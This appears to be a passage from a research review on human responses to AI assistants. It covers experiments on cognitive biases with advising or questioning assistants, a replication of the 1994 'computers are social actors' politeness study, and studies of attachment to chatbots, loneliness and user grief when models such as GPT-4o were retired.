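The assistant itself can also prompt reflection by asking questions instead of giving answers. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science to public policy, tested this with four groups totalling 3,793 adults in the UK and the US (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). One group had no AI, and another could choose to consult an assistant built on Gemini Flash 2.5. A third had to send the assistant at least one message before answering each question. The fourth had to do the same, but its assistant had instructions to withhold answers and ask questions, such as what the person was assuming.

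The tasks measured four well-known biases. Adding an obviously poor option can make a similar one look better (the decoy effect), and people may keep a worse meeting room because they have already paid for it (sunk cost). They may abandon the more reliable route to an airport after one unlucky trip (outcome bias), or let a random number influence an estimate (anchoring). The table, partly calculated from BIT's regression results, shows the size of each bias for three of the groups. The anchoring figures are shifts in the median estimate of daily births in the US, and the others are differences in percentage points.

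| Bias | No AI | Assistant that advised | Assistant that asked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy effect | 10 | 30 | 17 |
| Sunk cost | 29 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias | 32 | 10 | 25 |
| Anchoring | 24,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

The assistant that asked questions did not significantly change any of the four biases. The one that gave advice reduced three of them but made the decoy effect worse. This may be because the assistant could recognise the decoy and then recommend the option the decoy was meant to promote, as it did in BIT's own tests. The pattern resembles the meal experiment. Withholding an assistant's answers limits the harm from bad advice but also gives up most of the benefit of good advice.

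The questions had one significant effect. People who discussed a moral dilemma with the questioning assistant gave more similar answers to its two cases, diverting a train to save five people and pushing a man in front of it. Whether that is an improvement depends on one's moral views, since there are serious arguments for treating the cases differently.

BIT then took the assistants away and gave everyone new versions of the decoy and sunk cost problems. It found no significant difference between the groups, and so no sign that either advice or questions had taught people to avoid the biases on their own.

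Uneven dropout makes these results less certain, despite the large sample. Only 65% of the people assigned to the questioning assistant finished, compared with 94% of those with no AI, and the people who left differed from those who stayed. BIT calculated that some of the results could shrink or even reverse under worst-case assumptions about the dropouts. The experiment also measured biases in people's own decisions instead of planting errors in the advice, so it is only indirect evidence about over-reliance.

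### Does general AI training help?

Training is attractive because it requires no change to the software, but 20 hours of it did not prevent harm from flawed advice in the Pakistani trial. In the older experiment by Skitka and colleagues, training reduced only errors of commission. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which interrupting doctors as they made a decision improved diagnosis more than teaching them about bias beforehand.

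Romeo and Conti list knowledge of AI among the factors that influence automation bias, and note that poorly designed explanations may mislead inexperienced professionals who know little about AI. But people who know more about AI may also differ in education or caution, so comparing them with people who know less doesn't show what effect a course on AI would have. In the experiment on plans, familiarity with generative AI did not significantly predict how accurately people judged the work.

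General training is limited because users who know that models make mistakes still don't know which answers are wrong. Suppose an assistant gets 5 of 100 answers wrong and a user accepts 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong. On average, the user follows 4.5 wrong answers and rejects 9.5 right ones. If a course makes the user warier and acceptance falls to 80% for right and wrong answers alike, the user follows 4 wrong answers and rejects 19 right ones. On average, the course prevents half an error but leads the user to reject 9.5 more right answers.

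Training people to check advice should work better if it helps them tell right advice from wrong. A course could teach doctors to compare each recommendation with the patient's test results before accepting it. A trial could randomise which doctors receive the training and which recommendations contain errors, and measure whether trained doctors reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice.

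### When the assistant does the reflecting

A remedy can stop working even if people are as prone to over-reliance as before. The forcing designs in the meal experiment relied on people having to think for themselves while the advice was missing. The meal decision aid could not write their first answer for them, but a language-model assistant can. Someone who must enter their own diagnosis before seeing the hospital's AI advice can get one from ChatGPT on a phone, and the form would look as if they had thought about the case independently.

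The other two designs are also weaker with assistants. People already have to ask an assistant before it gives advice, so requiring a click adds little. A 30-second wait helps only if people spend it thinking about the problem, and someone waiting for a long answer may switch to another window instead.

People can easily hand requests for reflection over to the assistant too. Staff who have to list the assumptions behind a plan can ask the assistant to list them. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o did part of this work by writing the multiple-choice options for the assumptions exercise. Participants could write their own answers instead, but they could also complete the exercise by recognising a plausible assumption without having to think of one.

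Asking the assistant to examine its own work may correct a slip, but if it misread a contract the first time, its list of assumptions may rest on the same misreading. In interviews, Kim and colleagues had people repeat their questions using follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. Of 47 final answers, 44 stayed the same and three changed from wrong to right. People's confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. The sample is small, but it illustrates the risk that people feel they have checked an answer when the assistant has mostly repeated it.

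## Do people still treat the machine as a social being?

People usually soften their criticism when talking to each other. If they do the same when talking to an assistant, they may challenge its answers less than they should and rate it more kindly than it deserves. Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves argued in the 1990s that people do treat computers this way, a claim known as "computers are social actors" (CASA).

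Nass and Reeves argued that the human brain evolved when only living creatures, and mostly humans, behaved socially, so it reacts to social cues from a machine as if they came from a person. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) described people as applying social rules "mindlessly", for example when they apply gender stereotypes to computers. People don't have to believe that a computer has feelings to react this way. The reaction also shouldn't depend on experience, because a few decades are too short for the brain to evolve a different one. If that is right, people today should respond to a plain desktop computer much as people did in 1994.

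### The 1994 politeness experiment

Students usually give kinder answers about a lesson when their teacher asks than when a stranger does. The 1994 experiment tested whether people are similarly polite to a computer. Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment from the original scripts, so her paper, *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes the procedure in detail.

Thirty Stanford undergraduates, all daily computer users, worked with a computer tutor. It showed them 20 facts about American culture, and they rated how much they knew about each. They believed the computer was choosing facts to suit their knowledge, but everyone saw the same 20. They then took a 12-question test. The computer told each student that they had answered eight questions correctly, the same eight for everyone, and praised its own teaching with remarks such as "this computer performed extremely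 well". This praise made the polite reply obvious.

Finally, the students rated the tutoring and scoring on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful" and "friendly". Ten did so on the same computer, ten on an identical computer in another room and ten on paper. The researchers avoided anything that might make the computer seem human, so it had no voice or face and never called itself "I".

The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. Ratings also varied less among students who used the same computer, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. A fuller report, *Are people polite to computers?*, adds that ratings given on paper were also lower, and that a second study with 30 people and a talking computer gave the same result.

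The test statistic implies a d of about 1.6, twice the usual threshold for a large effect. But with ten people per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 2.6. With groups that small, a difference is significant only if the sample d is above about 0.9, so if the true effect had been small or medium, any significant result would have exaggerated it.

### Heyselaar's replication

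Heyselaar repeated the procedure in 2022 with 132 people from a Dutch university's participant pool, leaving out the paper questionnaire. The average rating was 5.7 whether people answered on the same computer or the other one (d = −0.03). The interval for d was about −0.4 to 0.3, which rules out an effect close to the original in size but does not rule out a small politeness effect. Ratings also varied about equally in the two groups.

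Her explanation is that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop as they get used to it. The students in 1994 used computers every day, but mainly for e-mail and word processing, so a computer that commented on their answers was new to them. She notes that other researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021.

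These examples don't fit the explanation very well. Text chatbots were hardly an everyday technology in 2003, and most people still had little contact with robots in 2021. Unless researchers measure familiarity separately, they can call a technology new whenever the effect appears and old whenever it doesn't. Heyselaar's experiment didn't vary familiarity, since everyone used an ordinary desktop computer.

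The original study may have overestimated the effect, although the similar result with a talking computer makes a fluke less likely. Heyselaar also could not get the original model of computer, and her participants rated lessons about a foreign culture.

She also raises the possibility that people now assume computers are connected. Participants may have been polite on both machines because they thought the tutoring computer would receive the ratings they typed in the next room. The scores offer some support for this, because 5.7 is close to the 5.6 that students in 1994 gave on the same computer and well above the 4.5 they gave on the other one. But Dutch students three decades later might use the scale differently. A paper questionnaire could have helped settle this, since few people would expect the computer to receive answers written on paper.

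Researchers still rely on the original claim despite the replication. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) presents unconscious politeness toward computers as established. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) describes the core assumption as still valid, except possibly for desktop computers. That is a large exception, because the 1994 experiment used a desktop computer and, according to the theory, familiarity makes no difference.

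### Two predictions for language models

If novelty produced the effect, social responses to assistants should weaken as assistants become as ordinary as word processors. The responses should last if social cues produced the effect, because an assistant provides many more cues than the 1994 tutor did. It uses "I", replies to what the user has just written and may refer back to last week's conversation.

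Borges and Gill (2026), in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, defend a version of the second view. They interpret Heyselaar's result as a sign that people now need more cues before they respond socially. Borges built an assistant called Liv on Anthropic's Claude, gave it a name, a picture and a phone number, and added it to group chats with his friends. One friend asked Liv why it hadn't reacted to a photo of her baby. Borges and Gill interpret her question as a sign that she was hurt, but she may have been joking. Their evidence comes from 12 interviews and two months in which Borges observed the one assistant he had built. A rising threshold also has the same weakness as the novelty explanation, because any failure to find a social response can be attributed to too few cues.

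There is better evidence that human-like cues matter. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (2025) pooled experiments from 142 papers (41,642 participants) that varied how human-like a text chatbot was. People had somewhat stronger social responses to the more human-like chatbots (g = 0.36, where g is a version of d corrected for small samples). This doesn't show that the response is automatic, because people may knowingly prefer a friendlier chatbot. It also doesn't show whether the effect lasts once people are used to the chatbot.

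In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026) compared how people treat machine and human partners that do the same job equally well. They pooled 146 studies of chatbots, robots and virtual characters. Negative numbers in the table mean a weaker response to the machine.

| Response | Difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
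|---|---|---|
| Helping or sharing with the partner | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Moral concern, such as guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Liking the partner | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Relying on the partner under uncertainty | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Disclosing personal information | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 |

People relied on machines and confided in them about as much as they did with humans, but were less generous to them. Politeness in the 1994 sense is a small kindness, so it probably belongs with generosity, where machines fared worst. The difference in generosity counts against the claim that people treat machines just like people. People may still treat machines more kindly than mere objects, but these comparisons didn't test that.

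Results also depended on whether people interacted with the machine in real time. People who only imagined an interaction held machines less responsible than humans for what happened and saw them as worse on relational qualities, such as rapport and empathy. Neither difference was significant in studies with real-time interaction. This fits the idea that cues matter, since someone reading a description of a chatbot gets few of them.

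Zhou and colleagues found no robust trend by year of publication in the responses they could test. This is only weak evidence against the novelty explanation, because researchers keep moving to newer machines, so people could be losing interest in each machine while the average stays the same. The search for studies ended in February 2024, so few of those studies can have involved a language model assistant.

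### The same words with a different label

Experiments that change only the label, like those on advice, test the automatic response more directly. If the cues in a message trigger the response by themselves, the label should make no difference.

Students behaved much more socially when they thought they were talking to a person rather than a computer in a 2003 experiment by Shechtman and Horowitz, reported in *Media Inequality in Conversation*. The 130 students discussed which items would be most useful after a plane crash in the desert. All the replies came from the same set of scripts, but some students were led to think they came from a computer program and others from a student in the next room. Those who thought their partner was human wrote longer comments and made an average of 11.9 remarks that dealt with the relationship, such as compliments, compared with 2.8 among the others.

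Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, played 40 students the same recorded questions in a mock job interview. Students smiled during 13% of the questions if they thought the interviewer was human and 8% if they thought it was a computer. They also filled silences more often when they thought the interviewer was human. Their ratings of the interviewer did not differ significantly, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Smiling seems less deliberate than choosing a compliment, so beliefs about the interviewer may affect even fairly spontaneous behaviour.

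Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, did a similar test with text from a language model. In two linked experiments, 492 students in Germany took turns with a partner answering eight questions. Some answered small-talk questions, and others answered "deep talk" questions about subjects such as their most treasured memory. The partner's replies had all been written beforehand, some by real students and the rest in 2024 by Google's PaLM 2 in the role of fictional students. Participants then rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which overlapped more from one picture to the next.

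When participants believed that their partner was human, they felt closer after PaLM 2's deep-talk replies (4.48) than after those of real students (3.85). The difference for small talk was not significant. PaLM 2's deep-talk replies contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. But the comparison used only six human and six AI partners, so other differences between their texts could have contributed.

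Telling people that their partner was an AI lowered closeness after deep talk from 4.17 to 3.72, averaged over AI-written and human-written text. It also made their own answers about 8% shorter. The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", and the published averages imply that both kinds of text scored about 3.7 when labelled as AI. However, the label's effect on the AI's advantage was not statistically significant, so the advantage could have disappeared by chance.

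### How far a label effect counts against an automatic response

The label experiments show that social responses are not purely automatic, because people took into account what they believed about their partner. In Kleinert and colleagues' experiment they had good reason to, since a student who shares a treasured memory is confiding in them, while an AI must have made the memory up.

People's social response to the machine may still be partly automatic. Among people who knew that they were reading an AI's replies, closeness rose by 1.02 points over the conversation, compared with 1.33 among people who thought the same replies came from a human. The first group may have reacted to social cues involuntarily, or they may have knowingly played along, much as readers grow fond of a character in a novel.

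Labels may also affect people who don't fully believe them. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which people wrote longer answers to a chatbot introduced as human than to one introduced as a chatbot, even though most suspected that both were chatbots. The introduction may have acted as a social cue. But people who suspected a chatbot may not have been sure, and someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of a human reader has a reason to make more effort.

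None of these experiments compared new users of the technology with experienced ones, so they can't show whether social responses to assistants will fade, or whether feelings formed in a single session last through weeks of use.

### Has anyone repeated the politeness experiment with a language model?

No one seems to have repeated the 1994 procedure with a language model, so politeness toward assistants is not yet tested. This matters to companies that ask for ratings inside the chat, because politeness would make those ratings too high.

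A retest would need a new version of the "different computer" condition. Someone who opens ChatGPT on a second laptop is still using ChatGPT, and may expect it to remember the first conversation. Researchers could give everyone the same lesson from one assistant, then have them rate it through that assistant, through another company's assistant or on paper. They should also ask whether participants thought the first assistant would see their ratings.

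The researchers could also test the two predictions by giving half the participants a chatty tutor and half one as impersonal as the 1994 tutor, and by recruiting both new and experienced users. If novelty drives politeness, experienced users should be less polite to both tutors. If cues drive it, even experienced users should be more polite to the chatty tutor. As with algorithm aversion, repeating the experiment over several years would give stronger evidence about familiarity. Each comparison would need about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.3, more than 17 times as many as the original experiment had.

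## Do feelings for a chatbot still fade within weeks?

People can feel close to a chatbot after one conversation. If that feeling disappears within weeks, chatbots can neither help lonely people much nor make many people dependent on them. Before ChatGPT, two research teams followed people long enough to see whether such feelings last, and they reached opposite conclusions.

### Mitsuku and Replika

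Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis (2021) had 118 people talk to the chatbot Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. Mitsuku chose its replies using hand-written rules and had won a prize for the world's best social chatbot four times. After each conversation, participants rated, among other things, how much they liked the chatbot, how much they had told it about themselves and how intimate the exchange felt. Scores fell from one conversation to the next, and feelings of friendship were low.

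Croes and Antheunis interpreted this as a novelty effect, because people enjoyed their first conversation with Mitsuku and then found it predictable. They also said in van Zundert's *Interview on chatbots* (2019) that Mitsuku repeated itself, retained little from earlier conversations and sometimes gave incomprehensible replies.

For *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships*, Skjuve and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 users of the companion app Replika over 12 weeks. The users' bonds with the chatbot grew gradually, much as friendships between people do, although the pace varied widely. Technical problems could hold a relationship back or end it.

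The findings may disagree because Replika's users had chosen the app, while Croes and Antheunis assigned Mitsuku to their participants, who were mostly students. Suppose 100 people try a companion app, and 80 get bored within a fortnight while 20 grow fond of it. A researcher who pays all 100 to keep talking will find that feelings fade on average, but one who interviews the app's users three months later will mostly meet the 20 and find that feelings grow.

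The chatbots also differed, because Replika already used a language model for some of its replies. That places it between the earlier chatbots and today's assistants. Users' growing bonds with Replika may therefore have been an early sign of how people respond to language models, or they may only reflect who uses companion apps.

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) partly separated these explanations by assigning a chatbot to people who already had an AI companion they had chosen. The 110 participants talked to a plain "Study Bot" once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. Being assigned a chatbot therefore doesn't stop people from warming to it. But about a quarter of the participants dropped out, perhaps because they liked the bot less, and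 the experiment had no comparison group of people without companions.

### A month with a warm or a cold model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a much larger experiment, with a sample of 2,028 adults demographically matched to the UK census. Participants talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. As in the Mitsuku experiment, the researchers assigned the chatbot, but a third of participants had already used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

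Each participant got one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, which differed in how much their replies encouraged a friendship with the user. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and expressed interest in a relationship with the user. The coldest was formal and distant.

Kirk and colleagues controlled the warmth of the replies with a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is another list that researchers add to these while the model writes. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs so that adding it made the replies warmer and subtracting it made them colder. Adding half of it had a weaker effect than adding all of it. Written instructions to "be friendly" would have been less precise, and users could have overridden them in conversation. In a preliminary test with 297 people,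 the replies seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the researchers added more of the vector, and hardly less coherent.

The researchers also randomly varied whether people discussed personal matters or UK politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people from the same pool of volunteers had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so comparing these two groups gives weaker evidence than comparing versions of the model.

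### Enjoyment

After each conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how engaging the model was. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points higher in the twentieth.

This looks like the Mitsuku result, but people's loss of interest in the warm models explains only about half of the change. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19 per session, or nearly 4 points. If only the novelty of talking to a machine were wearing off, both should have fallen. People seem to have tired of the friendliness rather than the conversations. They also didn't come to see the warm models as less useful, because they rated the two kinds similarly for helpfulness throughout.

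Similarly, people at first found the model 2.6 points more engaging when they discussed personal topics than when they discussed politics, but the difference averaged over the month was not significant.

The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that Mitsuku disappointed people because of its poor memory. Participants noticed whether Llama remembered them, rating its memory at 84 out of 100 when it could use earlier conversations and 33 when it could not. But remembering made no detectable difference to how engaging or likeable they found Llama. Mitsuku's incomprehensible replies may have mattered more, since Llama can usually follow the current conversation even with no memory of earlier ones.

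### Sadness at parting

Once a week, participants also rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended. People with warm models were about 6 points sadder on average than people with cold ones. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones. Most of this rise came in the final week, so it may have been a reaction to the approaching loss of daily access to the model rather than a sign of attachment that had grown steadily all month.

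Participants also felt less understood and less connected as the weeks passed, by 1.7 points a week on average and slightly more with the warm models. This concerns Kirk and colleagues because those feelings would be expected to grow in a good friendship. They don't find the fall in enjoyment worrying in itself, since excitement also fades in human relationships while attachment deepens.

To check the ratings against behaviour, the researchers let participants spend extra time at the end of the study saying goodbye to the model. After a month of conversations, 44% did so. The odds were half as high after a single conversation, which implies that about 28% did. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness, but that alone would not explain why more did so after a month. Those who said goodbye rated their sadness at parting at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 36 among the rest.

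The goodbyes are weaker evidence that warmth creates the attachment. They did not differ significantly overall between the warm and cold versions, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Almost 16% of that group felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for the other versions.

Kirk and colleagues then divided participants by whether their enjoyment and their sadness at parting rose or fell over the month.

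| | Enjoyment rose | Enjoyment fell |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness at parting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Sadness at parting did not rise | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers interpret the 23% who enjoyed the model less but were sadder to leave it as showing signs of dependence. Ratings vary from week to week for many reasons, so some people would have ended up in that group by chance. Comparing the randomly assigned versions is more informative because chance should affect them all equally. For every 23 people who got a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. With warmth and personal topics combined, it was about one more for every 11 people.

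### Which part of the Mitsuku result survived?

Enjoyment also declined with warm language models, but not with cold ones. The decline was modest, at about 3 points out of 100. The Mitsuku experiment used a different scale, so we can't say whether the decline was smaller here.

The idea that people form no bond with an assigned chatbot did not carry over to language models. Participants were sadder to lose the model after four weeks than after one, even though those with warm models enjoyed it less. But on average, they still saw the AI as more like a tool than a friend, so the finding that people felt little friendship toward the chatbot Mitsuku may carry over.

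It's also not certain that the change of machine caused the difference in results. Croes and Antheunis asked about friendship and intimacy, not sadness at parting. Their participants might also have said they were a little sorry to say goodbye to Mitsuku if someone had asked. A direct comparison would randomly assign people to an old scripted chatbot or a language model and ask both groups the same questions.

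The amount of warmth also mattered. Adding half of the steering vector produced the most engaging model and the most attachment, while adding all of it put people off. To place ordinary assistants on this scale, Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 rate how relationship-seeking the replies were from 1 to 10. Ratings rose by about one point a year. The median 2025 model was about as warm as Llama with 28% of the vector added, not far below the 50% that produced the most attachment. If assistants kept getting warmer at that rate after 2025, people could become more attached to assistants that aren't sold as companions.

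### Does a month of conversation make people less lonely?

In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people who talked to warm models had a slightly better mood right after a conversation than people who talked to cold ones, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, the two groups did not differ in emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which combined loneliness and contact with others, was 0.04 (interval −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals exclude even effects researchers would call small. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

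Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, also found no benefit from a more engaging style. They randomly assigned 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for four weeks by text, by neutral voice or by engaging voice, and varied whether the conversations were personal. Neither difference had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But everyone used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

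In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or, as a control, to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, but with about 90 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming than Replika over the following four weeks.

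The overall result might hide larger effects on some people. Participants who saw Replika as more human also reported that it had affected their relationships more. But this measure counted helpful and harmful effects alike, and the researchers did not assign people to see Replika as more human, so the finding doesn't show that seeing it that way is harmful.

*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned 296 first-semester students to text a supportive chatbot called Sam, text a student they didn't know, or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely. Sam's messages contained more empathy than the students' did, and texting Sam improved people's mood in the short term, but it reduced loneliness no more than keeping the journal did.

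One possible reason is that students showed far less empathy toward Sam than toward each other, so they may have missed the benefit of supporting someone else. Another is that a fellow student can invite you to a party. But the paired students had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, which gave the human partners an advantage. Most participants also weren't very lonely to begin with.

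A third of the students in human pairs exchanged contact details at the end, whereas very few of those who talked to Sam continued afterward. That is closer to the Mitsuku result than one might expect from the 44% who said goodbye to Llama. Someone can be sad to say goodbye to a chatbot without wanting to keep talking to it once the researchers stop paying for the conversations.

### Taking an assistant away

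Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, reversed the usual design by taking AI assistants away from people who already used them. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. This design avoids the problem of assigned users, because everyone had chosen to use ChatGPT before the experiment began.

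Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which gave up AI for longer. The p-value of 0.028 implies a confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero. The two-week group also reported more in-person contact with others. Among the 442 participants who answered again two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. Broader measures of wellbeing did not change significantly.

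Few of these people were mainly looking for a friend. About 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3% of the topics in their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that when they didn't have ChatGPT, they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead. The result therefore supports the idea that practical help from an assistant can replace small interactions with people more than it supports the idea that attachment to a chatbot causes loneliness.

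Participants also inevitably knew whether they had given up AI for a day or a fortnight. Someone who makes that effort may expect to feel better or arrange to see friends to fill the time. Giving the control group one day without AI reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

If the effect is real, it doesn't contradict the earlier null results. Years of use may gradually change whom people turn to for help, even if adding ten minutes of chat a day changes little. Consistent with this, the benefit of stopping was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts, although it did not depend on daily time on ChatGPT. An experiment the size of Guingrich and Graziano's also could not reliably detect a change of 0.10.

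### Heavy use over longer periods

Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This is a correlation rather than an experimental result, because the researchers did not decide how much each person talked. If lonely people talked to the chatbot for 20 minutes a day and everyone else for five, the heaviest users would still be the loneliest at the end of the month, even if the chatbot had no effect.

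Repeated surveys can show whether isolation or chatbot use came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over 12 months. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used them more this way tended to feel more isolated at the next survey.

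Only the first of these links remained when Folk and Dunn replaced their single question about isolation with a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more, but greater use no longer predicted a loss of connection. Even when chatbot use comes before isolation, it may not be the cause. Someone whose friendships are slowly weakening might turn to a chatbot in March and feel isolated by July, but would have felt isolated anyway. The survey accounted for some major events, such as breakups and moving house, but gradual changes are harder to record.

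*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that between 26% and 30% of participants said they used chatbots socially at each survey, and that average use did not change significantly over the year. This is evidence against a general loss of interest, but average use could also have stayed stable because new users replaced those who got bored and left.

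*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by following the same people. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters and other personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of these, 108 had stopped using Character.AI and 331 were still using chatbots. Among those 331, the number who described their relationship with chatbots as some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

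For these people, interest lasted much longer than a few weeks. But nearly two thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey, and people who had lost interest in Character.AI may have been less inclined to respond. The share of original users who continued could therefore be anywhere from 28%, if everyone who didn't answer had quit, to 91%, if none of them had. This range doesn't account for people who tried a companion and gave up after three days, because the survey began with people who were already users.

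Zhang and colleagues also found that people who remained more engaged with chatbots had lower wellbeing, which was linked to spending less time with others in person. They measured all three together in the second survey, so it isn't clear which led to which. Someone who has become unhappy may see their friends less and talk to a chatbot more.

### When a company changes the companion

Long-term users' reactions when a company alters or removes a chatbot suggest that attachment does not always fade within weeks. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play after pressure from regulators. Users could still talk to their companions, but many felt that the companions were no longer the same. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, cites research in which users compared the change to their companion's death and felt betrayed by the company. Other research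 found signs of mourning and worse mental health.

Replika sold companionship, so its users might have been unusually prone to attachment. The removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT is better evidence about general-purpose assistants. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and withdrew GPT-4o from most users. People protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored the old model within days.

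Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. About 6% did both. Others objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice of model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, and people may exaggerate their grief in a public campaign. The posts show that some people become attached to a general-purpose assistant, but they can't be used to estimate how common this is.

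In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, users described grief at how different their partners seemed on GPT-5. Some tried to recreate the old personality by writing detailed instructions for the new model, while others thought this was impossible. The roles of companion and assistant also overlap. In *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a survey and interviews with heavy users, people used both ChatGPT and Replika for a mix of company and practical help.

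The campaign also lasted much longer than brief annoyance at an update would. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #Keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. During that time, OpenAI began switching some emotional conversations in ChatGPT to other models, then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Posters' reasons included the relationship they had built with GPT-4o, the shortcomings of its replacement and the way OpenAI had made the decision. A few committed people can sustain a long campaign, so this too is evidence that attachment can last, but not that it usually does.

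*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions between 2023 and 2026 when a company changed or ended an AI companion. It analyses about seven million Reddit posts and comments from before and after 19 of them, and compares the companion communities with forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to allow for unrelated changes in mood. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. Several kinds of distress rose more when a change removed or restricted the features that people used to maintain the relationship.

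The average rise is probably larger than it would be for a typical product change, because Do and colleagues included an event only if users lost access completely or there was a documented negative reaction to it. They also measured communities rather than individuals, so part of the rise could come from distressed users posting more often while contented ones stayed silent. But these problems affect comparisons among the 19 changes less, so the link between losing relationship features and greater distress is more convincing than the average rise.

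Users of a general-purpose assistant have therefore shown the same kind of grief that followed Replika's change in 2023. Nobody has yet measured what share of ordinary ChatGPT users grieve when a model disappears. There is early evidence that advance warning helps. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, warning people before ending an immersive conversation with an AI reduced their feelings of loss, especially among those who were more attached. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o in 2026, but no comparison group got less, so the protests that followed don't show whether the warning helped.

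## Does a person with an assistant still do worse than the better of the two alone?

A hospital can have doctors diagnose alone, have them consult a model, or, in principle, have the model diagnose alone. Most experiments compare only the first two, so they can show that AI helps people, which researchers call augmentation, but not whether people improve on the AI's performance alone. A stricter standard, synergy, requires a person with AI to do better than either does alone.

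Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analyzed 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

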